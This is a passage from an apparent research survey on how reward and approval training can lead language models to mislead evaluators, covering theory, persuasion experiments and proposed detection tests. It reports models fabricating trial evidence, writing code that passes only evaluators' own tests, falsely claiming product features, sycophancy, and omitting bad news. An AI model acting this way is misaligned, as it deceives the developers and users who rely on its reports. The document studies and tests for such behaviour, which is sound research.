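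### Which mistakes a capable model will exploit

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between predictable and random errors. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts its developers can't observe. In the paper's model, the system answers a factual question, the evaluator forms her own best guess, and the system gets a reward if its answer matches hers.

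An evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given what the system can observe, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose a rater wrongly passes 20% of broken patches. If these errors are random, the rater still calls any given broken patch "broken" four times out of five, so that answer earns the most reward. If the error rate is the same but the errors all fall on patches with timing faults, which the system can recognize, the system earns more by answering "works" for those patches. When a question is yes-or-no and the system knows the answer, a mistake is learnable if the rater errs more than half the time on some class of cases the system can identify.

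Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is optimal across all variations of its environment is dishonest. Such a system, which they call an *evaluation simulator*, reports what the evaluator would conclude, because the reward depends only on matching the evaluator. A real model is not perfectly optimal and may never discover a particular mistake. But a more capable model can recognize more kinds of cases, so more of the evaluator's mistakes become learnable.

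The risk remains even if all feedback during training is correct. Suppose human labels are right for every piece of code used in training but would be wrong for code with very subtle faults. A system that reports the truth and one that predicts the labels then behave identically during training and differ only on the subtle cases. The second theorem shows that a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce either one, but it doesn't establish how likely each is. Both results also depend on the assumption that the system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables.

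Because this system answers by naming a value, an evaluation simulator makes false statements. A model limited to true statements has the same incentive to predict the evaluator, but it uses the prediction to choose which true report to give. If evaluators almost never ask about a check that the report omits, the model can predict that mistake very reliably.

How evaluators decide close calls also affects what training rewards. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model post-training on human comparisons as a judge comparing two answers, one from a system that knows the truth and one from a system that is guessing. The truth is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 1, and the judge has an estimate of it that is off by at most a known amount. She rejects an answer that contradicts her information, but sometimes both answers look plausible.

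Suppose her information can be off by up to 0.5. She then finds a guess of 0 plausible half the time and a guess of 1 plausible a quarter of the time. If she picks at random whenever both answers are plausible, the guessing system wins 25% of comparisons with a guess of 0 and 12.5% with a guess of 1. It therefore panders by giving the moderate answers she is most likely to find plausible. Hörner and Onuchic show that she can remove this incentive by favouring the less expected answer when both are plausible. If she does so to exactly the right degree, every guess wins about 21% of the time, and the informed system does best by telling the truth.

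Tying the reward to the judge's belief about which system is informed would bring the pandering back, because two equally credible answers would have to receive the same reward. This is consistent with the earlier result that a score linear in the evaluator's posterior doesn't reward selection. That result averages over all of one model's answers, good and bad. Here two systems compete, so the informed system loses any credibility the guessing system gains.

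Their result shows that comparisons can support honesty, but it depends on the judge breaking ties in a particular way when she has no stake in how she breaks them. The game between strategic speakers also has other equilibria, including one in which the messages carry no information. There is no obvious reason why training with ordinary raters would reach the truthful equilibrium.

### Learning a signaling policy from experience

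The reweighting formula explains only why an existing habit grows. Research on algorithms that learn to persuade shows that, given certain information, a learner can find something close to the most persuasive policy without knowing the evaluator's beliefs.

Li and Lin study a sender that doesn't know the receiver's prior and infers it from her actions. In the coding case, suppose the model marks every working patch "passes" along with a share b of the broken ones, and announces b to the developer. With equal stakes, she merges a "passes" patch if her prior odds that a patch works are at least b. Each decision shows whether her odds are above or below b. If her prior is 0.30, her odds are 3/7, or about 0.429, so she rejects at b = 0.5, merges at 0.25 and 0.375, and rejects at 0.4375. Ten such steps narrow the possible range of her odds to about 0.001. The model then sets b slightly below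 its estimate, because she would reject every patch if b were even slightly too high.

A developer who sees the same sender repeatedly might reject a patch she would rather merge, so that the sender thinks she is harder to persuade and gives her better information later. The algorithm discourages this by waiting a number of rounds before acting on her response, which delays the benefit until it is not worth the immediate loss. This works only if she values later rounds less than the present one. In that case, the sender's total loss over T rounds, compared with knowing her prior from the start, grows only like (log T)². Li and Lin prove that if she is fully patient, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that shrinks to zero.

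That speed requires the sender to already know both sides' payoffs, the true frequency of each state and a lower bound on the receiver's prior probabilities. Two other papers vary these requirements for *Markov persuasion processes*, in which a sender meets a series of receivers and each receiver's action affects the situation the next one faces.

*Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a sender that knows the receivers' payoffs but has to learn its own payoffs, the prior and how actions change the situation. The sender's algorithm is optimistic about actions it has rarely seen, so that it explores them. It is pessimistic about the prior, so it recommends an action only if the receiver would want to follow the advice under every prior that still fits the data. The total loss grows like √T, provided that each action is clearly the best one for the receiver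 in some reasonably common set of cases. Without a condition of this kind, the sender may never learn how to persuade receivers to take some action.

Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Persuasion Processes*, study a sender that initially knows none of this, not even the receivers' payoffs, but sees how each receiver's choice turned out for her. Such a sender can't give advice worth following in every round, because it needs some rounds to learn what receivers want. It can reduce the receivers' losses by accepting more loss itself. If it limits its own total loss to the order of T^α, where α is between 1/2 and 1, the receivers' total loss from following bad advice is of the order of T^(1−α/2). At α = 2/3, both grow like T^(2/3), which for a million rounds means an average loss of about 1% per round, up to constant factors. No algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general.

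These algorithms are purpose-built, and none of the three papers trains a language model. Their senders also announce each policy to receivers who take it into account, or who follow advice because it has been reliable. A frozen reward model is easier to optimize against because developers can query it as often as they like and it doesn't adjust its scores to influence later policies. Training against it requires no estimate of anyone's prior because the training only has to raise the score.

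### What slows or redirects the process

The drift penalty gives little protection against behaviour that is already common. Raising a behaviour's rate from p to 100% adds at most ln(1/p) to the distance from the starting model, which is 1.6 for a starting rate of 20% and 6.9 for one in a thousand. If the behaviour earns one extra unit of reward, a pressure of 3 raises its rate from 20% to 83%, but from one in a thousand to only 2%. Repeated training can weaken this protection. Three rounds at a pressure of 1, with drift measured from the latest model each time, raise the odds of the behaviour as much as one round at a pressure of 3, as long as the reward gap stays the same.

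As Shapira and colleagues put it, optimization "can amplify but does not create" a bias. In their formula, a behavior that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and one that starts with a very small probability grows slowly. Leaving out one sentence is common in ordinary writing, so it can spread quickly. Running a check ten times and reporting only the best result takes several unusual steps in a row, so training would need more pressure or more rounds to make it common. The theory therefore predicts simple omissions and vague wording well before anything like a designed signaling policy.

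Rewarding correctness reduces hidden failures mainly by reducing the number of failures. Suppose the training program runs check B itself and gives extra reward for a pass. A failing patch earns the same correctness reward whether or not the report mentions the failure, so the reward gap between omission and disclosure doesn't change. At a pressure of 3, the model still hides 83% of failures. But if training cuts failing patches from 70 to 20 in every 100, hidden failures fall from 58 to 17.

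Correctness can have a larger effect if the model sometimes fixes a failure. Suppose that in 2% of the cases where it would disclose the failure, it also repairs the patch and explains what went wrong, and that this earns 4 units compared with 1 for an omission. At a pressure of 1, omissions still rise from 20% to 25%. At a pressure of 3, they fall below 1%, because the repaired patches score so much higher that they replace almost all other responses. This example has the same structure as one from Shapira and colleagues, who show that rare, highly rewarded answers can reverse the direction of change. More pressure can therefore reduce omissions if the best-rewarded answers are honest and the starting model produces them often enough.

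Lying is the main alternative to selective truth, and training leads to it wherever false claims get more approval and go unchecked. A truthful but selective policy is therefore most likely where evaluators verify what a report states but rarely look for what it omits, as when a developer reruns every test named in a report and no others.

All these percentages come from an idealized calculation that assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and an optimizer that finds the exact maximum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets neither condition and that errors in the reward model could change the predicted effects. The direction of change is more dependable than its size, especially under weak pressure, where the direction depends only on which kind of report has the higher average reward.

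## What has been observed in trained models

The percentages in the last section came from invented rewards and an idealized optimizer. Several groups have trained real language models, most of them small, to persuade or to win approval, and measured how the models' messages changed. Their clearest results concern lying. There is less evidence of models staying truthful but becoming selective about what they say.

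### Rewarding a change of mind

Cheng and You took claims from four collections of human debate, including a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. The sender was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the reader was a fixed Llama model with 8 billion, which rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. After training on about 2,700 claims, the sender's average gain over three rounds of conversation rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. With only one message, the average gain stayed close to zero, going from −0.01 to 0.03.

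The improvement carried over to readers that were not used in the sender's training. Over three rounds, the gain with a Mistral model rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, and with a Qwen model from 0.80 to about 0.87. The sender had therefore learned more than how to persuade one particular reader, though the increase with Qwen is small. It was still a weak persuader compared with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with no such training, which moved the original reader by 1.27 points.

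It is harder to say whether the sender learned information design. The sender always argued for the claim it had been given, and no hidden fact varied from case to case, so there was nothing to compare its messages with. Cheng and You point to examples in which training made the messages more specific. In one, the claim was that ice melts when sufficiently heated, and the reader was surprisingly neutral at first. The untrained sender appealed to "fundamental principles of thermodynamics", and the reader stayed neutral. A trained sender gave the melting point, discussed salt and pressure, and persuaded the reader.

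The same message contained the false claim that continued heating gradually raises the melting point of ice. The reader then cited the explanation of melting as a reason for its greater confidence. The mistake did not lower the sender's reward, which depended only on the reader's answer.

Cheng and You also found that larger, untrained models repeated themselves less from round to round, which they interpret as adaptive disclosure. A debater that only avoids repeating itself would produce the same pattern. The experiment does establish that reinforcement learning on a reader's decisions makes a model better at changing those decisions, at least when the reader is another language model.

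### Inventing evidence

To study how a model persuades, researchers need to know what information it has. Cheng and colleagues built a suitable environment from the Old Bailey's records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. They split each trial into separate items of evidence, such as one statement by one witness. A language model labelled how strongly each item pointed towards guilt or innocence and which items overlapped, and crowdworkers largely agreed with the labels. The environment uses the payoffs from Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example.

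In that study the court eventually saw all the evidence, whereas Wei and colleagues let the prosecutor choose which evidence to show. Their prosecutor, a Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, read every item and argued for conviction in three rounds. After each round a larger model, playing the juror, estimated the probability of guilt. A neutral juror started at 0.5, and a "stubborn" one, instructed to demand overwhelming proof, started at 0.1. The researchers trained on 1,121 trials and tested on another 100.

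| Against the stubborn juror | Before training | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in belief, 4B prosecutor | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Average rise in belief, 8B prosecutor | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per trial | about 1 | more than 6 |

Fabrications can be counted because the list of evidence is fixed. A claim counted as fabricated if it asserted a specific new fact, such as a named person, a document or a date, that appeared in none of the items. Unjustified inferences and exaggerations went into other categories. A language model did the counting. In a check on 30 sets of arguments, human annotators agreed with 95% of its judgments about which forbidden strategies the prosecutor had used.

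One trial concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained 4B model mostly used real evidence. It reported that a constable had found the clothes under a bed, in a locked room that one of the defendants opened. It left out testimony from the other defendant's wife that she had carried the bag into the front room herself, although it had considered that testimony in its reasoning. It also overstated how hard the room was to enter. The juror's belief in guilt rose from 0.1 to 0.45, and the juror would still have acquitted. In the second round, the model cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house, timed to the minute. Neither was in the evidence, and video surveillance did not exist at the time of the trial.

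This counts against the idea that a model trained to persuade will stay truthful, but the experiment gave the model little incentive to do so. The juror's instructions warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but said that whatever it revealed was always true. The juror was therefore alert to omissions but had no defence against fabrication. The substitution argument in the last section predicts that a model will select among true statements when its evaluator catches false statements but overlooks omissions, which is the opposite of this juror. The prosecutor's prompt did ask it to be honest, but honesty was not rewarded. The untrained model also already fabricated about once per trial, so training had an existing habit to amplify.

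Bayes plausibility shows how badly the juror misjudged the prosecutor. If 10% of defendants were guilty and she knew the prosecutor's policy, her beliefs would average 0.10. Because the reward was linear in her belief, no style of argument could then raise the average reward. After training, however, her beliefs averaged 0.96. Some of that gap may exist because the 10% prior is too low for real Old Bailey trials. The rest exists because she took six invented claims per trial at face value. The experiment is therefore closer to the case of the frozen evaluator than to the textbook case, in which the judge knows the prosecutor's policy.

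The linear reward also gave the model a reason to keep going after it had won, which a reward only for convictions would not have done. In a forgery trial, the juror had reached 0.92 after two rounds. The trained 8B model then cited three numbered exhibits that didn't exist, including a recorded confession under oath.

Models lied more to tougher evaluators. After training, they fabricated at least once in nearly every trial before the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials before the neutral one. A plausible reason is that real evidence often couldn't satisfy the stubborn juror, so fabricating evidence increased the reward more. Training also increased fabrication on tasks outside the training set. The 8B model's fabricated claims more than doubled when it played a house seller or a nutritionist.

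Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 sets of arguments, adjusting for case difficulty, prompt and model. Distorting real evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly correlated with a high final belief, but so was plain logical argument. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from the others, so training could strengthen whichever were easiest to find. The models often failed to recognize their own inventions as false, so not every fabrication was a deliberate lie.

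The study counts the prosecutor's fabrications but not its omissions. Its list of 42 strategies classifies framing as acceptable, and the prosecutor's task included choosing which evidence to show. Selective emphasis may have increased along with fabrication, or fabrication may have replaced it.

### Withholding without lying

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on a task where the goal is selective disclosure. An agent acts for a client, such as a tenant negotiating rent, and deals with a counterparty who would profit from knowing the client's budget or deadline. Some of the client's information is necessary for the task and safe to share. The agent should use the rest without revealing it.

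For this part of the training the reward was

U − 0.5 × L

where U scores progress on the client's task from 0 to 1, and L measures leakage. To compute L, a second model that had never seen the client's file read the agent's reply and listed the private facts it could infer. A judge model compared the list with the truth. L is the share of private facts recovered, with more weight on those that would do more harm. As in the persuasion model, then, the reward depended on what a reader came to believe.

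| Model | Private information recovered, before and after | Task score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% |

Withholding private facts did not make the agents worse at the task. The trained Qwen and Llama agents kept 86.5% and 82.5% of their reduction in leakage when the counterparty was a Claude model, which they had not trained against. Huang and colleagues also trained a version by checking replies directly against the list of private facts, without asking a reader what could be inferred from the replies. That version leaked 22.6 percentage points more.

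The researchers then checked whether the agents had started to lie instead of staying silent. They sampled 500 replies from each model before and after training, had a judge model flag false or misleading statements, and verified the flags by hand. At most 3.1% of replies contained such statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a language model to control what a reader infers without making it lie more. This is important to the argument, and this experiment shows it more clearly than any other here. But the model was explicitly rewarded for withholding information, while the thesis is about withholding that nobody asked for. The counterparty in the experiment also cannot give approval.

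This result probably differs from the Old Bailey result because lying had less advantage over omission here. Stating a false budget hides the real one no better than stating none, so a tenant's agent had little to gain by lying instead of staying silent. The prosecutor gained far more from inventing a confession than from omitting an alibi. In the last section's calculation, the same comparison determines whether a model lies or omits.

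Huang and colleagues limited their scenarios to information that the client is entitled to keep private, and excluded cases where the law requires disclosure. In these scenarios, the trained behaviour serves the person the agent works for. The same skill would be a problem if the model used it on a developer or user it was supposed to inform.

### Approval from people who cannot check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the best-known experiment on approval training with human evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a contest problem.

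The question-answering experiments used two reward models. One was fitted to human judgments of arguments on this task, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the programming experiments, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest available tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program.

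The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, and paid them more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question and access to the passage, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
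|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely increased how often the answers were correct. The evaluators did not put in less effort afterward. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

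Each question had only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have given an error rate of 50%. The readers' error rate was 58.5%, so they would have done better to ignore the model. That can't happen to someone who updates correctly, so they must have misjudged the arguments they saw. They had little chance to judge them well, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read in three minutes.

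Wen and colleagues describe how training changed the model's arguments. The trained model sometimes used selective emphasis, cherry-picking fragments of the passage that supported a wrong answer, which could fool even an evaluator who looked up the quotation. Both the starting model and the trained model fabricated evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's looked authoritative. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The trained model also contradicted itself less. These descriptions come from examples, so they don't show how much of the extra approval came from true fragments and how much from false ones.

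The programs show that the model learned which checks its evaluators run. After training, its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's testing immediately. Training also made wrong programs more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests instead of reading the code.

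The study became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary approval training teaches models to mislead. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on it and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). On the question task, the training program cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and they estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. When they reran the original setup, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

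They then fixed the setup for one of the three cases, questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell slightly, from about 52% to 50%. They also ran a version that restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly because of the missing text, but the newer model or the reasoning step must account for some of the remaining difference from the original result.

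According to the ICLR Blogposts review, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That fairly describes many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should be unable to see the passage. The original paper mentions neither restriction.

The rerun involved no human evaluators, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training still stands, but its explanation changes. If neither the model nor its reward model has access to the facts, training can only improve persuasiveness. Once both had access, the model could give correct answers, which earned more reward, and training reinforced them, as in the last section's example of the repaired patches.

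The question task also fits the thesis poorly because the thesis concerns a model that knows more than its evaluator. On this task, the model usually knew less than the people judging it, since they had the passage and it didn't. Its arguments could hardly conceal information it had never seen. The programming result fits the thesis better, but nobody has rerun it. It also has a milder version of the same flaw, because the training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The program also limited solutions to 384 tokens, and that limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

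### Rewarding satisfied users

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that has information the user lacks. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The paper uses a simulated shop in which an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also sees some or all of the products' features.

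The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had a feature the customer had asked for. In a third of the cases the assistant knew the product had it, in a third it knew the product didn't, and in the rest it had no information. They compared a Llama model before and after approval training aimed at users' immediate satisfaction, and used a second model to classify what the assistant claimed.

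| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before training | Claimed the feature was there, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures make it possible to calculate what a claim was worth to a customer. The three situations were equally common, so before training the assistant's own information backed

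87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) = 73%

of its claims that a product had the feature. After training the figure was 97.8 ÷ (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9) = 39%, hardly better than the one third that an assistant making the claim every time would achieve. Meanwhile the assistant went from making the claim in 40% of conversations to making it in 83%. A customer who had learned to trust the earlier version would now be in the position of the frozen evaluator, approving a message that had lost most of its meaning.

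Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. They found that those beliefs lost much less accuracy than its claims did, so the model still had the information but no longer reported it reliably.

Training multiplied the odds of claiming the feature by about 21 when the assistant had no information and by about 16 when it knew the feature was missing. In the reweighting formula, these multipliers correspond to values of about 3.0 and 2.8 for the product of reward advantage and optimization pressure. That is in the same range as the last section's examples at a pressure of 3, though the match is loose because the formula applies to one prompt at a time and these multipliers are averages over many.

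Liang and colleagues also looked for *paltering*, which they define as presenting literally true statements that are intended to mislead. An example is an assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns and omits its high risk. Paltering is the same as selective emphasis. Liang and colleagues report that approval training made it more frequent and more harmful to users' decisions. This result is closer to the prediction than any other finding on approval training.

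The measurement of paltering is less solid than the count of false claims. A language model labelled the answers and matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but the raters barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People apparently find it hard to tell from a single answer whether a true statement is misleading, as one would expect from the theory. Paltering and plain falsehood increased together, but the assistant faced no penalty for either, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have done if customers had caught the false claims.

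Something similar happened with ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind the product, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become markedly sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

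OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then. A trial that measures whether users like the answers can't show that training has gone too far in making them likeable.

This is evidence that approval from ordinary users can pull a widely used model towards messages that please them. It is weak evidence for a learned signaling policy. OpenAI made several changes at once, so its explanation is a diagnosis rather than an experimental result. The behaviour it describes was also mostly agreement and flattery, and did not involve the model withholding a particular fact it knew.

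### Predictions and findings

| Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|
| Rewarding persuasion makes a model more persuasive | Yes, with language models as readers (Cheng and You; Wei and colleagues) |
| A model lies if false statements help and cost nothing | Yes, in simulated trials (Wei and colleagues) and a simulated shop (Liang and colleagues) |
| Training can teach selective disclosure without more lying | Yes, when the reward explicitly asks for withholding (Huang and colleagues) |
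| Approval can rise while the work gets no better | Yes, with human evaluators (Wen and colleagues), but flaws in the training setup may explain much of it |
| Correct answers win when the model and its evaluator can both see the facts | Yes, in the one setting tested (ICLR Blogposts) |
| Approval training increases selective emphasis | Probably, though false claims rose with it and raters disagreed about what counts (Liang and colleagues) |
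| Approval training produces selection instead of lying when evaluators catch false statements | Not tested in these experiments |
| A model rewarded for a yes-or-no verdict stops at the approval threshold | Not tested; in the Old Bailey trials the reward kept rising with belief |

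## Testing a model when the facts are known

Experiments so far have not settled two predictions: that when evaluators catch false statements, approval training leads a model to report facts selectively instead of lying, and that a model stops disclosing information once it reaches the approval threshold. Testers can check both by controlling the evidence, because they then know which answers are good and what information the model had when it wrote its report. They can also change one feature of a case at a time.

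The six tests below all rely on this control. Researchers have run close versions of some, while others are so far only predictions from the theory.

### Building the cases

Suppose the testers prepare 200 patches, of which 60 work and 140 are broken, so the prior probability that a patch works is 0.30. For each patch, they give the model the results of six checks. Five are minor, and a working patch passes each with probability 0.8, while a broken patch passes each with probability 0.4. The sixth is decisive, since every working patch passes it and every broken patch fails it. The model then writes a short report to a developer, who decides whether to merge the patch.

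The list of evidence must be complete, because testers can recognize an omission or an invention only if they know everything the model saw. The Old Bailey trials that Wei and colleagues used meet this requirement. The prompt should also give the share of patches that work and state the developer's approval threshold in plain words, such as "I merge anything that is more likely than not to work" for a threshold of 0.5. Without a stated threshold, nobody can calculate the most persuasive report.

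The starting model and the trained model then write reports on the same 200 patches. If both leave out the decisive check equally often, approval training didn't cause the omissions. Testers can sample several reports per patch to reduce noise, but the sample size for any statistical test is still the number of patches, because reports on the same patch tend to be similar.

Testers who have the reward model can check for problems before training begins. They collect the starting model's reports on broken patches and compare the average reward of reports that mention the decisive failure with that of reports that don't. Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison for sycophancy and found that reward gaps were common and that the sign of the gap predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

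### Approval rate and the quality of what gets approved

The simplest test is to count how many patches the developer approves and how many of those work. Earlier sections derive the expected results for three kinds of report when the prior is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Profile | Patches approved | Approved patches that work | Broken patches approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: the report always gives the decisive result | 30% | 100% | 0% |
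| Optimal persuasion of an evaluator who updates correctly | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| Exploitation of a naive reader: the report gives the best two of the five minor checks | 76% | 39% | 66% |

Nearly every working patch gets approved in all three profiles, so the profiles differ mainly in the last column. With 140 broken patches, that column's margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the profiles apart. An approval rate clearly above 60% exceeds the cap of p ÷ t, which also shows that the developer has misjudged the reports. The third row depends on how much favourable evidence the broken patches offer, so testers who build different cases need to recalculate it.

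Wen and colleagues ran this test with human evaluators, but without the theory's benchmark for optimal persuasion. Two features of their design are worth copying: evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice. The researchers also calculated the rate of false approvals only on questions that both versions had answered wrongly. Otherwise, a trained model that solved all the easy questions would leave only hard ones among its errors, and evaluators would seem to have become worse at spotting mistakes.

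False alarms typically come from incompetence. A model that sincerely mistakes 43% of broken patches for working ones, and reports each of those as working, produces exactly the same profile as optimal persuasion. An approval rate can therefore show that reports lead to bad decisions, but not why.

### Changing only the evaluator

A persuasive policy depends on what it takes to get approval, even when the facts about a patch stay the same. Testers can check for this by giving the model the same broken patches under two approval rules. The developer merges any patch she thinks is more likely than not to work under the first rule, and only patches she is at least 75% sure will work under the second.

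An honest model discloses the decisive failure every time in both arms. The most persuasive policy recommends 3/7 of the broken patches at a threshold of 0.5 and 1/7 at 0.75, or 43% and 14%. With 100 broken patches in each arm, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 100 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.06

The predicted difference of 29 percentage points is almost five times the standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect it more than 99% of the time, so 100 cases per arm are enough. If a model adjusted only half as much, from 43% to 29%, the test would detect the change only about 56% of the time, and testers would need roughly 175 broken patches per arm to detect it 80% of the time.

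Changing the developer's prior works the same way. If the prompt is changed so that she expects 40% of patches to work instead of 30%, the model is predicted to recommend about 67% of broken patches, up from 43%.

This test is derived from the theory. The nearest experiment is in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked models for estimates such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, under which an estimate above a given number would send a donation to a good cause and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. A second prompt reversed only this rule. Most models' estimates tended to favour the good cause. In one run where a low estimate would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just under the cutoff of 40 million, while repeatedly describing its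 figures as honest.

Nobody could have found the bias by reading that answer alone, because 36 million is a reasonable guess. Testers can detect it only by comparing many answers to the two prompts. Similarly, if a coding model omits the decisive failure from one report, testers would have to compare many reports to detect a bias. However, the experiment varied the moral consequence of a number, not the threshold at which someone approves the model's work, so it validates the method more than the prediction.

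Betley and colleagues also explain that a negative result is ambiguous, because a model whose answers don't change may be unbiased or may have no preference between the outcomes. Approval training could produce two other kinds of model that would pass this test but fail the previous one. One has learned a single selective style that suits the average rater and uses it for everyone. The other was trained against a frozen evaluator and now recommends every broken patch at either threshold.

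A false alarm is likely if the two developers need different reports. Someone who merges only near-certain patches may want more detail, and a helpful model will provide it. The design above limits this problem because both developers would reject every broken patch if they saw the decisive result. They need that result equally, so if the model shows it only to the strict developer, a difference in their needs can't be the reason.

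### Adding one decisive fact

In another test, the testers start with a working patch, change the decisive result from "pass" to "fail", and leave the other evidence alone. They then count how often the model's report discloses the failure. The failure should count as disclosed only if a reader could learn of it from the report, since a model can mention a fact in a way that few people would notice.

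The leakage score of Huang and colleagues suits this purpose. A reader who had not seen the private record tried to reconstruct each fact from a reply, and a judge rated the reconstruction 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The score averaged four such readings per reply. Huang and colleagues wanted a low score because the facts were the client's secrets, but here a low score is a problem because the developer needs the facts.

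Brevity is likely to cause false alarms, because a report with room for only two of six results has to leave out four even if the model isn't hiding anything. Testers can account for this by comparing how often the model mentions the decisive result when it is a pass and when it is a failure. A model that is merely brief should omit it equally often in both cases.

Liang and colleagues ran a similar test in their simulated shop. Each of 1,200 scenarios had three variants that differed only in what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. Their figures allow the same comparison of good and bad news.

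| The assistant correctly told the customer that | Before approval training | After |
|---|---|---|
| the product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| the product lacked the feature | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| Difference | 26 points | 72 points |

Brevity can't explain a difference that grows this much, since "it has 5G" and "it doesn't have 5G" are about the same length. When the product lacked the feature, training replaced both honest and evasive answers with false claims, and the share of answers that left the matter uncertain fell from 26% to 6%. Testers would have to repeat the experiment with customers who catch false claims to find out whether the assistant would then omit bad news instead of lying about it.

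### Comparing the message with the full evidence

A good summary leads its reader to the decision she would have made after seeing all the evidence. Testers can check this by comparing two decisions on each patch, one from a developer who has read only the model's report and one from a developer who has seen all six results. If the same developer makes both decisions, she should make the one based on the report before seeing the full results.

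The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Under optimal persuasion, 30 of every 100 decisions differ, and in all 30 the report leads to a merge that the full evidence would have prevented. Careless reports should also produce some errors in the other direction. The exact version of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the pairs that differ and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as theirs if both directions were equally likely. Even six disagreements are significant at the 5% level if all of them favour merging, since the chance of a split that one-sided is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%.

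*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) ran a version of this test on a simulated travel agency. A language model given information about which bookings earned the agency more commission wrote recommendations to travellers. A second model read each recommendation and rated four impressions, such as trust and urgency, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a decision to accept or decline. Liu compared each decision with the same traveller's decision about the same trip after reading a plain list of facts. With a Qwen model as the reader, the recommendations raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points over 143 pairs. With a Llama model, they raised it by 3.0 points over 270 pairs, where only eight decisions changed, all towards accepting.

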